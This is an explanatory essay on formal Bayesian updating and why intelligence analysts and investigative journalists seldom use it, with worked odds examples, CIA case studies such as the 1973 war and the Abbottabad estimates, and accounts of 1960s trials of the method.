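# Why high-stakes practical inference seldom runs on formal Bayesian updating

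## What formal Bayesian updating requires

Bayes' theorem is a rule of probability theory for revising how likely a hypothesis is when new evidence arrives. In formal Bayesian updating, a person states numerical probabilities for a fixed set of hypotheses, states how probable each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis, and computes the new probabilities. Intelligence analysts, journalists, forecasters and people who evaluate public programs seldom do this calculation, though they all face the sort of problem the theorem describes. They have several possible explanations, the evidence comes in pieces, some of it is wrong, and somebody has to act on the conclusion.

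### The theorem in odds form

The version that is easiest to use by hand works with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form the theorem reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before a piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that the hypothesis is true and the evidence appears is the prior times the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Dividing this by the corresponding product for the hypothesis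 being false gives the posterior odds.

Suppose an analyst puts the probability that one country will invade another at 10%. A report then arrives that troops are moving toward the border, and the analyst judges such a report twice as likely if an invasion is coming as if it is not. Doubling the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such standoffs, 10 would end in invasion. If the report appears in 8 of those 10 and in 36 of the other 90, it appears in 44 standoffs, 8 of which end in invasion.

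A second report of equal strength from an independent source doubles the odds again, to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability stays at 18%. Once the first report exists, a copy of it is equally likely whether or not an invasion is coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Weak items of evidence can add up quickly when they really are independent. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, an article about a 1967 CIA experiment, Zlotnick explains this with two boxes of poker chips, one 60% red and the other 40% red. Someone draws chips from one of the boxes, putting each back before drawing the next. A red chip favors the mostly red box by 3 to 2, and a blue chip cancels a red one. After 12 red and 8 blue chips, the odds are a little over 5 to 1. After 56 red and 44 blue, they are well over 100 to 1, although the share of red has fallen from 60% to 56%.

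### What the user has to supply

A calculator can do the multiplication in formal Bayesian updating, but the user has to supply a complete set of mutually exclusive hypotheses, a prior for each, a likelihood for every item of evidence under every hypothesis, and a judgment of how far the items depend on one another.

In the example, "invasion" and "no invasion" cover every possibility by definition, but "no invasion" combines several explanations: a military exercise, a bluff to win concessions, a routine rotation of units, and the catch-all, which is the hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is true. The 40% chance of seeing a troop report without an invasion is therefore a weighted average over these explanations. If exercises make up a third of the "no invasion" probability and would produce such a report 80% of the time, while everything else would produce one 20% of the time,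 the average is 40%. In exercise season, exercises might make up two thirds, which would raise the average to 60%. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 2 to about 1.3, and the same report would raise a 10% prior only to 13%. Nobody can do this calculation properly for the catch-all, because nobody knows how probable the report would be under an explanation they haven't conceived.

Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, want hypotheses that exclude one another. They consider an absolutely complete set neither feasible nor desirable, and ask only that no relevant proposition be missing. This works in a criminal trial partly because the prosecution and the defense each have a version of events, whereas an analyst watching a border has no opposing party to state the alternative.

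Choosing the prior is difficult. It often starts from a base rate, which is how often an event of this kind happens in comparable cases, but someone has to decide which standoffs are comparable, and the theorem gives no rule for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this the problem of the priors and describes a long-running split over it. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also want it to be free from bias, which for them means, roughly, spreading probability evenly unless there is a reason not to.

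Disagreement over the starting odds matters less when there is plenty of evidence, because analysts who start with different odds tend to converge. Intelligence questions may not provide enough evidence for this. Zlotnick found that even a massive collection effort yielded comparatively few separate units of evidence, so the starting odds still greatly influenced the final odds. He thought that perhaps the best an analyst could do in that position was to report how far the evidence had moved the odds since the analysis began.

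The user also needs a likelihood for each item of evidence under each hypothesis. With six hypotheses and twenty items, that means 120 likelihoods, or 100 ratios if one hypothesis is the baseline. Each must allow for the chance that the source is mistaken or lying. These numbers are judgments even where the science is good. In its review of DNA mixture analysis, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) stresses that experts assign likelihood ratios rather than measure them, and that no sample has a single true ratio. It reproduces a textbook example by Jo-Anne Bright and Michael Coble in which the ratio for one small DNA profile depends heavily on the assumptions. Assuming that the victim's DNA was in the mixture gave a ratio of 4,143. Naming an untested brother of the suspect as the alternative source, instead of an unrelated stranger, gave 8.

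Dependence between items of evidence is the easiest input to overlook, because the formula will run without it. Multiplying the separate likelihood ratios is valid only if the items are conditionally independent, meaning that, given a hypothesis, learning one item does not change the probability of another. If two newspapers rewrite the original troop report and the analyst counts all three as separate, the odds rise to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, when the correct probability is still 18%. Zlotnick's working rule was to merge items so closely linked that appraising them separately would count them twice. A run of broadcasts on one propaganda theme, for example, became a single unit.

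Partial overlap is harder to handle. Two sources may have seen different units move but heard the same rumor about why. The analyst then has to choose a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 for the second report. A ratio of 1.3 would raise the probability from 18% to 22%. When many items overlap in this way, the analyst has to make many such judgments, and in the worst cases the computation becomes impractical.

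Because all these figures are soft, Zlotnick advised against relying on a single set. He wanted analysts to make several passes over the evidence with different numbers and see whether the conclusion held. Here is that exercise for the invasion example, after two independent reports of equal strength:

| Prior probability of invasion | Each report 1.5 times as likely if invasion is coming | Twice as likely | Three times as likely |
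|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 17% | 32% |
| 10% | 20% | 31% | 50% |
| 20% | 36% | 50% | 69% |

These inputs are all reasonable, so two sensible analysts could arrive at results in opposite corners of the table without either making an arithmetic error.

### Three meanings of "Bayesian"

People use "Bayesian" for this calculation, for a style of thinking, and for a standard of rationality. They often switch between these meanings when they argue about whether experts are Bayesian.

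Informal Bayesian reasoning means weighing base rates and asking how well the evidence fits rival hypotheses, without doing the calculation or necessarily using any numbers. For example, an analyst assessing a military build-up might ask how often build-ups of that size have ended in war, and whether the same report would have turned up during an exercise.

Bayes' theorem, used as a standard, describes how beliefs ought to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two core norms. Degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, and on learning something, a person should set the probability of the possibilities it rules out to zero and scale up the rest in proportion. According to the entry, beliefs should change as if the person had followed those steps, but other procedures could have the same effect. An agent is as-if Bayesian when some prior and the theorem would reproduce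 its behavior, whatever process produces it. Philosophers defend the standard with coherence theorems, some of which show that a bettor whose probabilities break the rules can be led into a sure loss.

All three meanings can appear in one criminal case. A laboratory computes a likelihood ratio for the DNA, and the judge or jury then combines it with the other evidence by intuition. Hicks and colleagues report that courts seldom use Bayes' rule, except perhaps in paternity cases, but they still treat the rule as the right guide to what a scientist may tell the court.

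The claim that high-stakes inference seldom uses Bayesian updating refers only to the formal calculation. An analyst who never multiplies odds may still reason well informally and reach much the same conclusion as someone who multiplies them.

### Where the calculation is routine

Formal Bayesian updating has an established place in clinical trials. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft recommendations, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026), describe how companies have used earlier trials as priors for later ones. For example, the main late-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment against recurrent *C. difficile* infection, formally incorporated data from a previous study, and the product won approval in 2022. Such a trial usually succeeds if the posterior probability of a large enough benefit exceeds a set level. The agency wants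 the company to fix and justify both the prior and the success criterion before the trial begins, and to examine in advance, often by simulation, how often the design would lead to a wrong conclusion. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, considers this demand for justification, more than the permission to use the method, to be the main message.

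Calling Bayesian methods "routine" needs some qualification even here. According to the Hogan Lovells note *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, regulators have long accepted these methods for certain products, but they have had a limited role in the pivotal trials that decide whether a drug reaches the market. The FDA's announcement of the draft also lists more limited uses, such as choosing a dose for the next trial or stopping a trial early when success or failure is already clear.

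DNA evidence is the other standard example. When a sample contains several people's DNA, laboratories increasingly use what NIST calls probabilistic genotyping software. The program compares how probable the laboratory result would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample with how probable it would be if only unknown people had. The analyst still chooses the hypotheses, the assumed number of contributors and other settings. The laboratory normally stops at the likelihood ratio, so one of the best-known successes of formal Bayesian methods is usually a calculation of only one term in the formula. Hicks and colleagues hold that the prior and posterior odds belong to the court. *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments* (Thompson, Vuille and colleagues, 2013) describes a continuing dispute over whether forensic scientists should consider priors at all.

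Both fields work with a few hypotheses, which someone fixes before doing the calculation. The same kind of evidence recurs across cases, so the likelihoods are based on data, whether patient outcomes or the frequency of genetic variants in a population. Practitioners can test the method beforehand on simulated trials or on mixtures made under known conditions. An institution also reviews the inputs or sets rules for choosing them. A warning of invasion meets few of these conditions. Formal updating is sometimes still possible in such cases. The searchers who looked for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, completed the full calculation for a single event.

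### Three explanations for low use

One explanation for the low use of formal Bayesian updating elsewhere is that analysts and reporters lack the training to put numbers on evidence, their organizations lack the software and time, and the officials or editors who read their work do not ask for likelihood ratios. If this is the whole explanation, training and support should lead more people to use the method and reach better conclusions.

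Another explanation is that the method leaves the hardest work undone. The theorem applies only after someone has thought of the right hypothesis, judged the source and noticed that two reports share an origin. If most errors happen at those earlier stages, even a skilled and well-supported user will gain little from the calculation. Zlotnick, who favored the method, partly accepted this view. He expected the mathematics to be used as a check on existing ways of working, not as a replacement, and he thought that tabulating the evidence item by item would improve an analysis even without the calculation.

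The remaining possibility is that good practitioners already approximate Bayes' theorem informally and so don't need the calculation. If so, the most accurate people's revisions to their estimates should roughly match the theorem in direction and size, and giving them the formula should change little. It might still help people who reason less well.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and the mix may differ between an intelligence agency and a newspaper. The remedy for the first is better training, for the second it is help with hypotheses and sources, and for the third it is studying what the best practitioners do. If analysts received training and full support and their conclusions still did not improve, that would be evidence against the first explanation, but it would not distinguish between the other two.

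## How intelligence analysts and journalists reach conclusions

In September 2001 the anthropologist Rob Johnston began a two-year research fellowship at the CIA to find out what hinders good intelligence analysis. He conducted 489 interviews, watched analysts at work and did some analytic tasks himself. His book *Analytic Culture in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2005) describes a job that consists mostly of reading, writing and getting colleagues to agree.

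### From the request to a first answer

An assessment often begins with a question from a policymaker. In the account Johnston presents as typical, the analyst first reads the "analytic line", what the agency has already published on the subject. The analyst then goes through the data, forms an answer and talks it over with the immediate group until they reach some consensus. Next, the analyst writes the assessment, colleagues comment on it, and it goes through a formal review.

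This account is vaguest about how the analyst forms an answer. When Johnston asked people how they did it, some said they looked for anything out of place, and others said they built a pattern and checked whether each new report fitted it. A few described something close to informal Bayesian reasoning. One looked for evidence that would rule possibilities out, and another drew up several scenarios and weighed which the evidence supported.

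These remarks are only weak support for the idea that good analysts already approximate Bayes' theorem, because interviews show what people believe about their own thinking. Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, warns that people looking back on how they reached a conclusion don't notice how they were influenced by their prior beliefs, their boss's wishes or the order in which they received information. Johnston also points out that he started four days after the attacks of September 11 and had no earlier study to compare his results with.

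Johnston's evidence is stronger on the social side of the job, which he could observe as well as ask about. Starting from the analytic line is reasonable, since last month's conclusion is a natural prior for this month's. But Johnston found that analysts then tended to look for current reports that confirmed the line, and seldom tested its hypotheses again. They considered how well a new report fitted the favored explanation, but not how well it fitted a rival one. A report that fits both equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds between them. Each paper that repeats the line also makes it look better supported, even if there is no new evidence.

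### Grading the sources

Someone has to decide how far to trust a report before it can count as evidence. NATO services commonly give each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. The letters run from A for a completely reliable source to E for an unreliable one, and the numbers run from 1 for a report confirmed by other independent sources to 5 for an improbable one. A source that nobody can judge yet gets an F, and a report that nobody can judge gets a 6.

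American analysts also have to describe their sources in words. Under *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, a finished paper should mention whatever affects a source's quality, such as access, motive, possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

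An internal National Security Agency note in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* describes a 1985 style manual that had a scale of certainty from A to D. Each level had a numerical equivalent and suggested words, such as "probably" for B and "tenuous" for D. The note's author thought the scale came from the linguists who transcribed and translated intercepted communications, and considered it a poor fit for reporting. A linguist can be sure of what a speaker said without knowing whether it was true.

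A letter grade meaning "usually reliable" doesn't give an analyst enough information to calculate a likelihood ratio. The analyst needs to know how often the source reports an invasion when one is coming and how often he reports one when none is. If those figures are 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4, and one report raises a 10% probability of invasion to 31%. The grade leaves out the second figure. A nervous source who takes every exercise for an invasion will have correctly predicted every invasion that happened, but his next warning is worth almost nothing because he would give the same warning before an exercise.

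The number grade has a different defect. It depends partly on whether the report agrees with what the service already believes, and those beliefs belong in the prior. An analyst who marks a report down for being surprising, and then weighs it against a skeptical prior, counts the same skepticism twice. With a 10% prior, cutting the likelihood ratio from 4 to 2 for this reason lowers the final probability from 31% to 18%.

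### Drafting, challenge and coordination

Most of the analysts Johnston interviewed named time as one of their greatest constraints. One recalled having 60% of the working day for long-term papers about 15 years earlier, but had only 20% to 25% by the time of the interview. Promotion seemed to depend on how many items an analyst got into the daily briefings. Another analyst had access to Bayesian tools and simulations but said that keeping up with the daily reporting left no time to use them.

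Lack of time may not be the only reason analysts skip structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step procedures that intelligence services teach for organizing analysis. For his dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency, and one in three said they never used the techniques. Use was associated with training (0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1) and, more weakly, with thinking the techniques valuable (0.23). Time pressure showed no statistically significant relation to use. A survey this small could easily have missed a modest effect of time, and analysts who already favored the techniques may have sought out the training. Still, the results suggest that when analysts say they don't have time for a technique, they are partly judging how useful it is.

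In nearly all their interviews for the RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce heard the complaint that the techniques take too much time. Advocates replied that using a technique early saves time later in editing and coordination. In a small sample of finished papers, only a minority used the techniques, and those papers generally considered a broader range of outcomes. Such counts may be too low, since a brainstorming session or a check of assumptions often leaves no trace in the published text. The agencies weren't routinely tracking how often analysts used the techniques.

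A draft then goes through coordination, in which colleagues, supervisors and often other agencies must approve it. An agency that can't persuade the others may record its dissent in a footnote. According to Johnston, these footnotes mostly show disagreements between agencies, and disagreements within an agency are harder to see. He also found a taboo against an agency reversing a position it has given to policymakers. One analyst said that in group analysis the senior expert tells everybody what he thinks, and they generally agree and go back to their own deadlines. When five colleagues have read the same reports and earlier papers, their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be.

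*In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) introduces an essay by Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, about how analysts' reasoning can go wrong. In October 1973, CIA analysts saw Egypt and Syria mobilizing and still judged war with Israel unlikely. Ten years later, their supervisor explained that they had decided not to panic until they saw X. When X happened, they decided to wait for Y, and then for Z, and by the time they saw Z the war had started.

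If signs X, Y and Z had each been twice as likely before a war as before an exercise, and had been independent, a 10% probability of war would have risen to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. Because the analysts looked for proof in each sign separately, they counted none of them. This is a good reason to do the calculation, or at least to keep a running total. However, the calculation would not have corrected the analysts' other mistake, which was to believe that Egypt couldn't attack until it had rebuilt its air force. President Sadat was planning to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet missiles. Analysts who had not thought of that kind of war would probably have set both the prior and the likelihoods too low.

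Davis admits that anecdotes are no substitute for systematic study. Courses on intelligence failure also leave out the many occasions when analysts waited for Y and nothing happened. Davis accepts that experts' fixed ideas usually produce satisfactory judgments, because most of the time events keep moving in the same direction.

### The final wording

Directive 203 tells analysts which words to use for a probability. They must pick one of two sets and are strongly encouraged not to mix them:

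| First set | Second set | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgments. Where appropriate, they should list developments that would alter their conclusion. These requirements are compatible with Bayesian reasoning, but the directive contains no procedure for arriving at the probability, and an analyst can comply without stating a prior or a likelihood. Such rules show what a finished paper should contain but very little about how its author reached the conclusion.

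The scale can also hide a revision. If new evidence doubles the odds, a 60% probability rises to 75%, but both are labelled "likely". At the bottom of the scale, a 1% chance and a 5% chance also share a label, although the difference would matter to a policymaker planning for a nuclear accident.

Analysts may add a confidence level, usually low, moderate or high, which reflects the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and their understanding of the topic. The directive bans putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A correct passage might read: "Country A will probably invade Country B this month. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one untested source."

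Both readers and analysts find this confusing. According to a National Intelligence University critique written in 2019 and published in 2024, the original 2007 directive never defined confidence levels. Agencies mostly agreed on the three labels but used different criteria for them, and "moderate" seems to have become the default. The argument continued after the 2015 revision introduced the two-sentence rule.

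Probability and confidence are hard to separate partly because source quality affects both. In a Bayesian calculation, evidence from a poor source has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it has already moved the probability less. The university's paper treats "almost certainly" with "low confidence" as nonsense. That is right if the near-certainty rests on the poor sources, but a judgment could also be almost certain because the prior was already very high.

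Reviews of analysts' papers also don't show whether their probabilities were accurate. ODNI scores a sample of products against the directive's standards, but van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questions whether the scoring is reliable or valid. Artner and colleagues note that the reviews don't attempt to assess accuracy. Analysts therefore get little of the feedback they would need to improve their calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events occur.

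Counting correct calls would be a poor remedy. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, imagine an analyst who believes there is a 60% chance that Syria's president will stay in power for the year. If her managers count hits, she can expect 0.6 points by predicting flatly that he will stay. If they instead give her as many points as the probability she assigned to what actually happened, an honest 60–40 forecast earns an expected 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. Claiming certainty that he will stay would earn an expected 0.6, so this scheme also rewards her for sounding surer than she is.

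The same article draws on 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates, the most formal assessments the agencies produce together, and finds that the estimates often devote most of their space to one or two possibilities. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which is not part of that set, is an extreme case. Its key judgments began with 42 paragraphs supporting the view that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs, while the main doubts about a nuclear program appeared in a two-paragraph text box.

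### The estimates on Abbottabad

Officials hunting for Osama bin Laden stated their confidence in numbers. The CIA had found a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, by following a man it believed to be bin Laden's former courier. Kompas (2011) reported that the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, often ended meetings about the hunt by going around the table and asking how sure each person was. President Obama heard a range of answers in March 2011. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the figures, mainly from a book by the journalist Mark Bowden. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most people seemed to be at about 80%, but some were as low as 40% or 30%.

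Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser say he concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks this misreads him and that the complaint shows he wasn't adopting a probability of 50%. But The Washington Times quotes Obama saying in a television interview after the raid that it had been "a 55/45 situation". He may have meant a number or only that nobody knew, and recollections after a famous success are poor evidence of which he meant.

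Morell told Bowden that everyone was looking at the same intelligence, and that he thought the differences in their figures had more to do with past experience. His own experience included the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. According to Kompas, people who had been present for operations that went badly were also warier. Less than two years earlier, an informant whom the CIA expected to lead it to bin Laden's deputy had blown himself up at a base in Khost, Afghanistan, killing seven CIA employees. The lowest figures came from a "Red Team" that had been told to be skeptical.

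Morell's 60% and the team leader's 95% are odds of 1.5 to 1 and 19 to 1, which differ by a factor of almost 13. If the two had agreed on the strength of the evidence, their prior odds must have differed by that factor. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute Morell's caution to his prior assumptions. It seems at least as natural to attribute it to doubt about the likelihoods, since he had learned from Iraq that a strong circumstantial case can turn up when the conclusion is false. The compound might have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other wealthy recluse. Nobody in the published accounts states how probable the evidence would have been under each of those explanations, so the source of the disagreement remains unclear.

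Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president should have received a single probability. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who can't tell the urns apart has a 60% chance of drawing red. If the 80% urn is twice as likely to be the one used, the chance is 67%. They say opinions should be combined the same way, with each weighted by its credibility. With equal weights, estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%. Friedman said in an interview on KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) that by settling on 50–50, Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

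The 69% figure itself shouldn't carry much weight. It averages four numbers, not the estimates of everyone in the room, most of whom were apparently near 80%. Leaving out the Red Team, which had instructions to doubt, raises it to 78%. Averaging also works only when the advisers share the same evidence, as Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge with an example. Two analysts both start with a 5% probability of war. One learns of secret arms imports and goes to 30%, while the other learns of air force exercises and goes to 40%. If each had known what the other knew, both would presumably have gone higher. By Bayes' theorem, the first analyst's evidence multiplied the odds by about 8 and the second's by about 13, so if the two items are conditionally independent, the combined probability is 84%, compared with an average of 35%.

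They also want to replace the confidence level with "responsiveness," or how far the estimate might move if the government waited for more information. Suppose the current probability is 70%. In one of their scenarios, the agencies have no new ways to learn more, and a month of further study would leave the estimate at 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, a month of collection has a 15% chance of proving that bin Laden isn't there, a 35% chance of proving that he is, and a 50% chance of changing nothing. The average future estimate is 70% in both cases. It has to be, because anyone who expects to become more confident should already be more confident now. But only the second scenario gives the president much reason to wait.

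This would probably have been more useful to Obama than a low or moderate confidence level. According to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers*, surveillance never confirmed that bin Laden was in the compound, and officials worried increasingly about a leak. Bin Laden was there when US forces raided it in May 2011, but that doesn't show that 95% was a better estimate than 60%, since one event is very little evidence of anyone's calibration.

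### From tip to publication

One analyst Johnston spoke to found the pace excruciating and wished for a degree in journalism instead of political science. Investigative reporters do similar work, though with less secret information and more involvement from lawyers. They start from a tip, a document or an odd pattern in public records, and have to end with something they can defend in print.

James Ettema and Theodore Glasser studied how journalists reach conclusions, first in *On the Epistemology of Investigative Journalism* (1985) and later in *Custodians of Conscience* (1998), a book based on interviews with prominent American investigative reporters. A daily reporter can usually quote an official and leave the official responsible for the claim, but an investigative reporter often accuses officials and so has to decide personally whether the accusation is true. Ettema and Glasser describe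 reporters screening tips, weighing evidence and fitting the pieces together until they reach a kind of moral certainty. Their interviews have the same weakness as Johnston's, and they also favor successful investigations over dropped ones, which seldom win prizes.

Mark Lee Hunter and colleagues teach a more explicit method in *Story-Based Inquiry* (2011), a manual published by UNESCO. The reporter writes the suspected story as a hypothesis a few sentences long, then breaks it into claims that can be checked separately. "The city let a contractor skip safety inspections because he paid the inspector" contains at least three claims: that the inspections didn't happen, that the contractor paid the inspector, and that the payment was the reason the inspections were skipped. The reporter looks for open sources such as court files, company registers and budgets before approaching people. If the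 facts contradict the hypothesis, the reporter changes it or drops the story. Hunter warns against trying to prove the hypothesis at any cost. The method leads reporters to state what they expect to find, but it starts with one main hypothesis, whereas a Bayesian would also want rival hypotheses.

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* comes closer on that point. The UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, produced it for people investigating human rights abuses and war crimes. It recommends keeping several working hypotheses open, and it separates checks on who posted an item, on the technical details of the file and on what the image shows. For example, an investigator might trace a video's first upload, examine its metadata and compare the skyline with satellite pictures. Neither manual requires numerical priors or likelihoods.

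Ivor Shapiro and colleagues interviewed 28 Canadian newspaper journalists for *Verification as a Strategic Ritual* (2013) and found that they insisted on checking small, easily checked facts, such as the spelling of a name, but were more relaxed about larger and vaguer assertions unless these were defamatory. This makes sense for the newspaper, since a misspelled name is easy to catch and embarrassing to miss, but it has little to do with how much the conclusion depends on each fact.

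Before publication, the reporter normally puts the allegations to the people accused. Editors then review the evidence, some publications use separate fact-checkers, and a lawyer may read the draft. These checks can all fail on the same story. In 2014 *Rolling Stone* published a student's account of a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity, and it retracted the article the following year. At the magazine's request, Sheila Coronel, Steve Coll and Derek Kravitz of Columbia University's journalism school investigated the failure. They found that the reporter had not reached three friends who had seen the student that night, and that she had asked the fraternity for comment without giving it enough detail to answer. The friends later disputed the article's account of what they had said, and the fraternity said it had held no party on the date of the alleged rape.

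Those checks would have been very informative, because the friends would probably have confirmed at least their own part in a true account and could easily have contradicted a false one. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, the story was highly responsive, and a few phone calls might have settled it. To see this, the reporter and her editors needed only the standard rule that a reporter should contact the people in the story, not Bayes' theorem.

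### Corroboration in Bayesian terms

The rule that a serious allegation needs two independent sources has a Bayesian justification. Suppose two officials each name which of ten contractors paid a bribe. They will agree if both know the answer and are honest, but only one time in ten if both are guessing, so a match favors knowledge over guesswork by 10 to 1. With a hundred contractors, the ratio would be 100 to 1, which is why reporters value agreement on an odd detail more than agreement on something anybody might have said.

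But the second official adds nothing if both heard the name from the same rival company, so the reporter has to find out how each came to know it. Robinson's *Tacit Knowledge and Intelligence Analysis* quotes a recent Bayesian proposal by Tucker for assessing matching testimony and independent routes of transmission. Tucker accepts that analysts usually can't list every possible origin of the testimony and must rely on background knowledge to pick out the likely ones. Bayes' theorem explains why independence matters, but the reporter can't use it to discover that both officials heard the name from the rival company.

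Reporters can also be wrong about what a source has confirmed. In October 1972 *The Washington Post* reported that Hugh Sloan, the former treasurer of President Nixon's campaign, had told a grand jury that Nixon's chief of staff controlled a secret fund. Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein explain in *All the President's Men* (1974) that they thought they had several confirmations, so a count of sources would have made the story look safe. One confirmation came from a Justice Department lawyer who was supposed to hang up before Bernstein counted to ten if there was a problem. The lawyer misunderstood the instructions and stayed on the line. Sloan did believe that the chief of staff had controlled the fund, but he hadn't told the grand jury because nobody had asked him.

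### What ends an inquiry

Intelligence analysts usually stop investigating when somebody needs the answer. They deliver the paper on time with whatever probability the evidence supports, and "roughly even chance" is an acceptable conclusion. Newspapers don't print accusations as probabilities, such as a 60% chance that a mayor took a bribe. Reporters more often continue until the evidence reaches a threshold of proof or the editor gives up on reaching it.

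The threshold for publishing is partly legal. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for libel in the United States has had to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In England, a publisher who relies on the defense of truth must prove on the balance of probabilities that the statement is substantially true. Editors often want more evidence than the law requires, because an error can also lose them their readers' trust.

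Decision theory can express the threshold for a decision as a probability. If publishing a false accusation is 19 times as bad as holding back a true one, an editor should publish only when the accusation is at least 95% likely to be true. The threshold differs for other decisions because their errors have different consequences. Obama could reasonably order a raid at odds close to even, while an editor with the same evidence and the same estimate of the probability could not have reported as fact that bin Laden lived in the compound.

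A high probability isn't always enough to publish an accusation. Suppose an audit finds bribes in 95 of 100 contracts that a ministry signed, without identifying which ones. The probability that any particular contract involved a bribe is 95%, but no responsible editor would name the official who signed it on that basis. The editor would want evidence connecting that official to that bribe, such as a payment record or a witness. An intelligence analyst wouldn't object to using the 95% as a base rate, whereas a reporter could treat it as a good reason to investigate but not as proof.

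## Trials of Bayesian updating in intelligence services in the 1960s and 1970s

Between 1967 and 1976, American intelligence agencies tried several times to get analysts to use formal Bayesian updating, in which they would set prior probabilities, assign likelihood ratios to the evidence and calculate updated probabilities. The idea came partly from laboratory work by the psychologist Ward Edwards and others, who had found that people revise their opinions less than their own readings of the evidence imply. If analysts did the same, they could continue to judge individual reports while a machine combined their judgments.

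### Identifying equipment and units

One early trial used an identification problem, which suits Bayesian updating unusually well. *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence* (Blunt, Luckie and colleagues, 1967) describes a pilot study at HRB-Singer, a contractor to the US Navy. A senior analyst filled in a table with the probability of each possible observation under each of 14 possible identifications. He took some of the figures from his files and estimated the rest. He and a computer then received the same observations. The computer applied Bayes' theorem to his table, while he ranked the identifications himself and sometimes bet up to $100 on each.

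The analyst's probabilities were much less extreme than the computer's. After 17 observations in one problem, he gave 43% to a candidate that the computer put at 99%. But some of the differences came from things he hadn't told the computer. He had said that he considered all 14 candidates equally likely at the start, but further questioning showed that he didn't. With his real priors, one candidate fell from 62% to 22% and its rival rose from 38% to 78%. He had also said that he considered only what had been reported, but he noticed what was missing too. In another problem, counting seven missing observations cut the leading candidate from 73% to 45%.

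Blunt and colleagues mostly compared the analyst's answers with the computer's, so the study is weak evidence that the computer was more accurate. It is better evidence that an expert can use priors and missing evidence without realizing it. That fits the idea that good practitioners approximate Bayes' theorem informally, though this analyst also gave inconsistent answers when the same problem came up again.

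The CIA similarly used the method to identify military units from photographs. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* calls this "a perfect application." In his example, a group of ten tanks has a 90% chance of appearing if the unit is a motorized rifle battalion and a 10% chance if it is an infantry unit, a likelihood ratio of 9. Analysts guessed such figures at first and later supplemented their guesses by studying known units. The calculation often clearly favored one type of unit even when a few items in the photograph didn't fit.

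A photo interpreter can look at many rifle battalions and count the tanks, but analysts in the 1960s had no comparable set of Soviet attacks on China to study.

### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence tried Bayesian updating on a political question whose answer it already knew. Zlotnick reports that the team set the odds as of January 1962 at 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union soon shipping strategic missiles to Cuba, then worked through the evidence that arrived during the year.

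The team gave each unit of evidence a likelihood ratio and, where its accuracy was in doubt, a reliability rating between 0 and 1. For reports that might be pure invention, the model raised the ratio to the power of the rating. One unit, for example, was a set of reports that a Cuban had compared NATO's bases to a belt around the Soviet Union and said that Cuba would become its buckle in September. The team judged this 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not, but rated its reliability at only 0.5, which reduced the ratio to about 1.2. Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow were slight evidence against missiles, and the two units nearly cancelled out.

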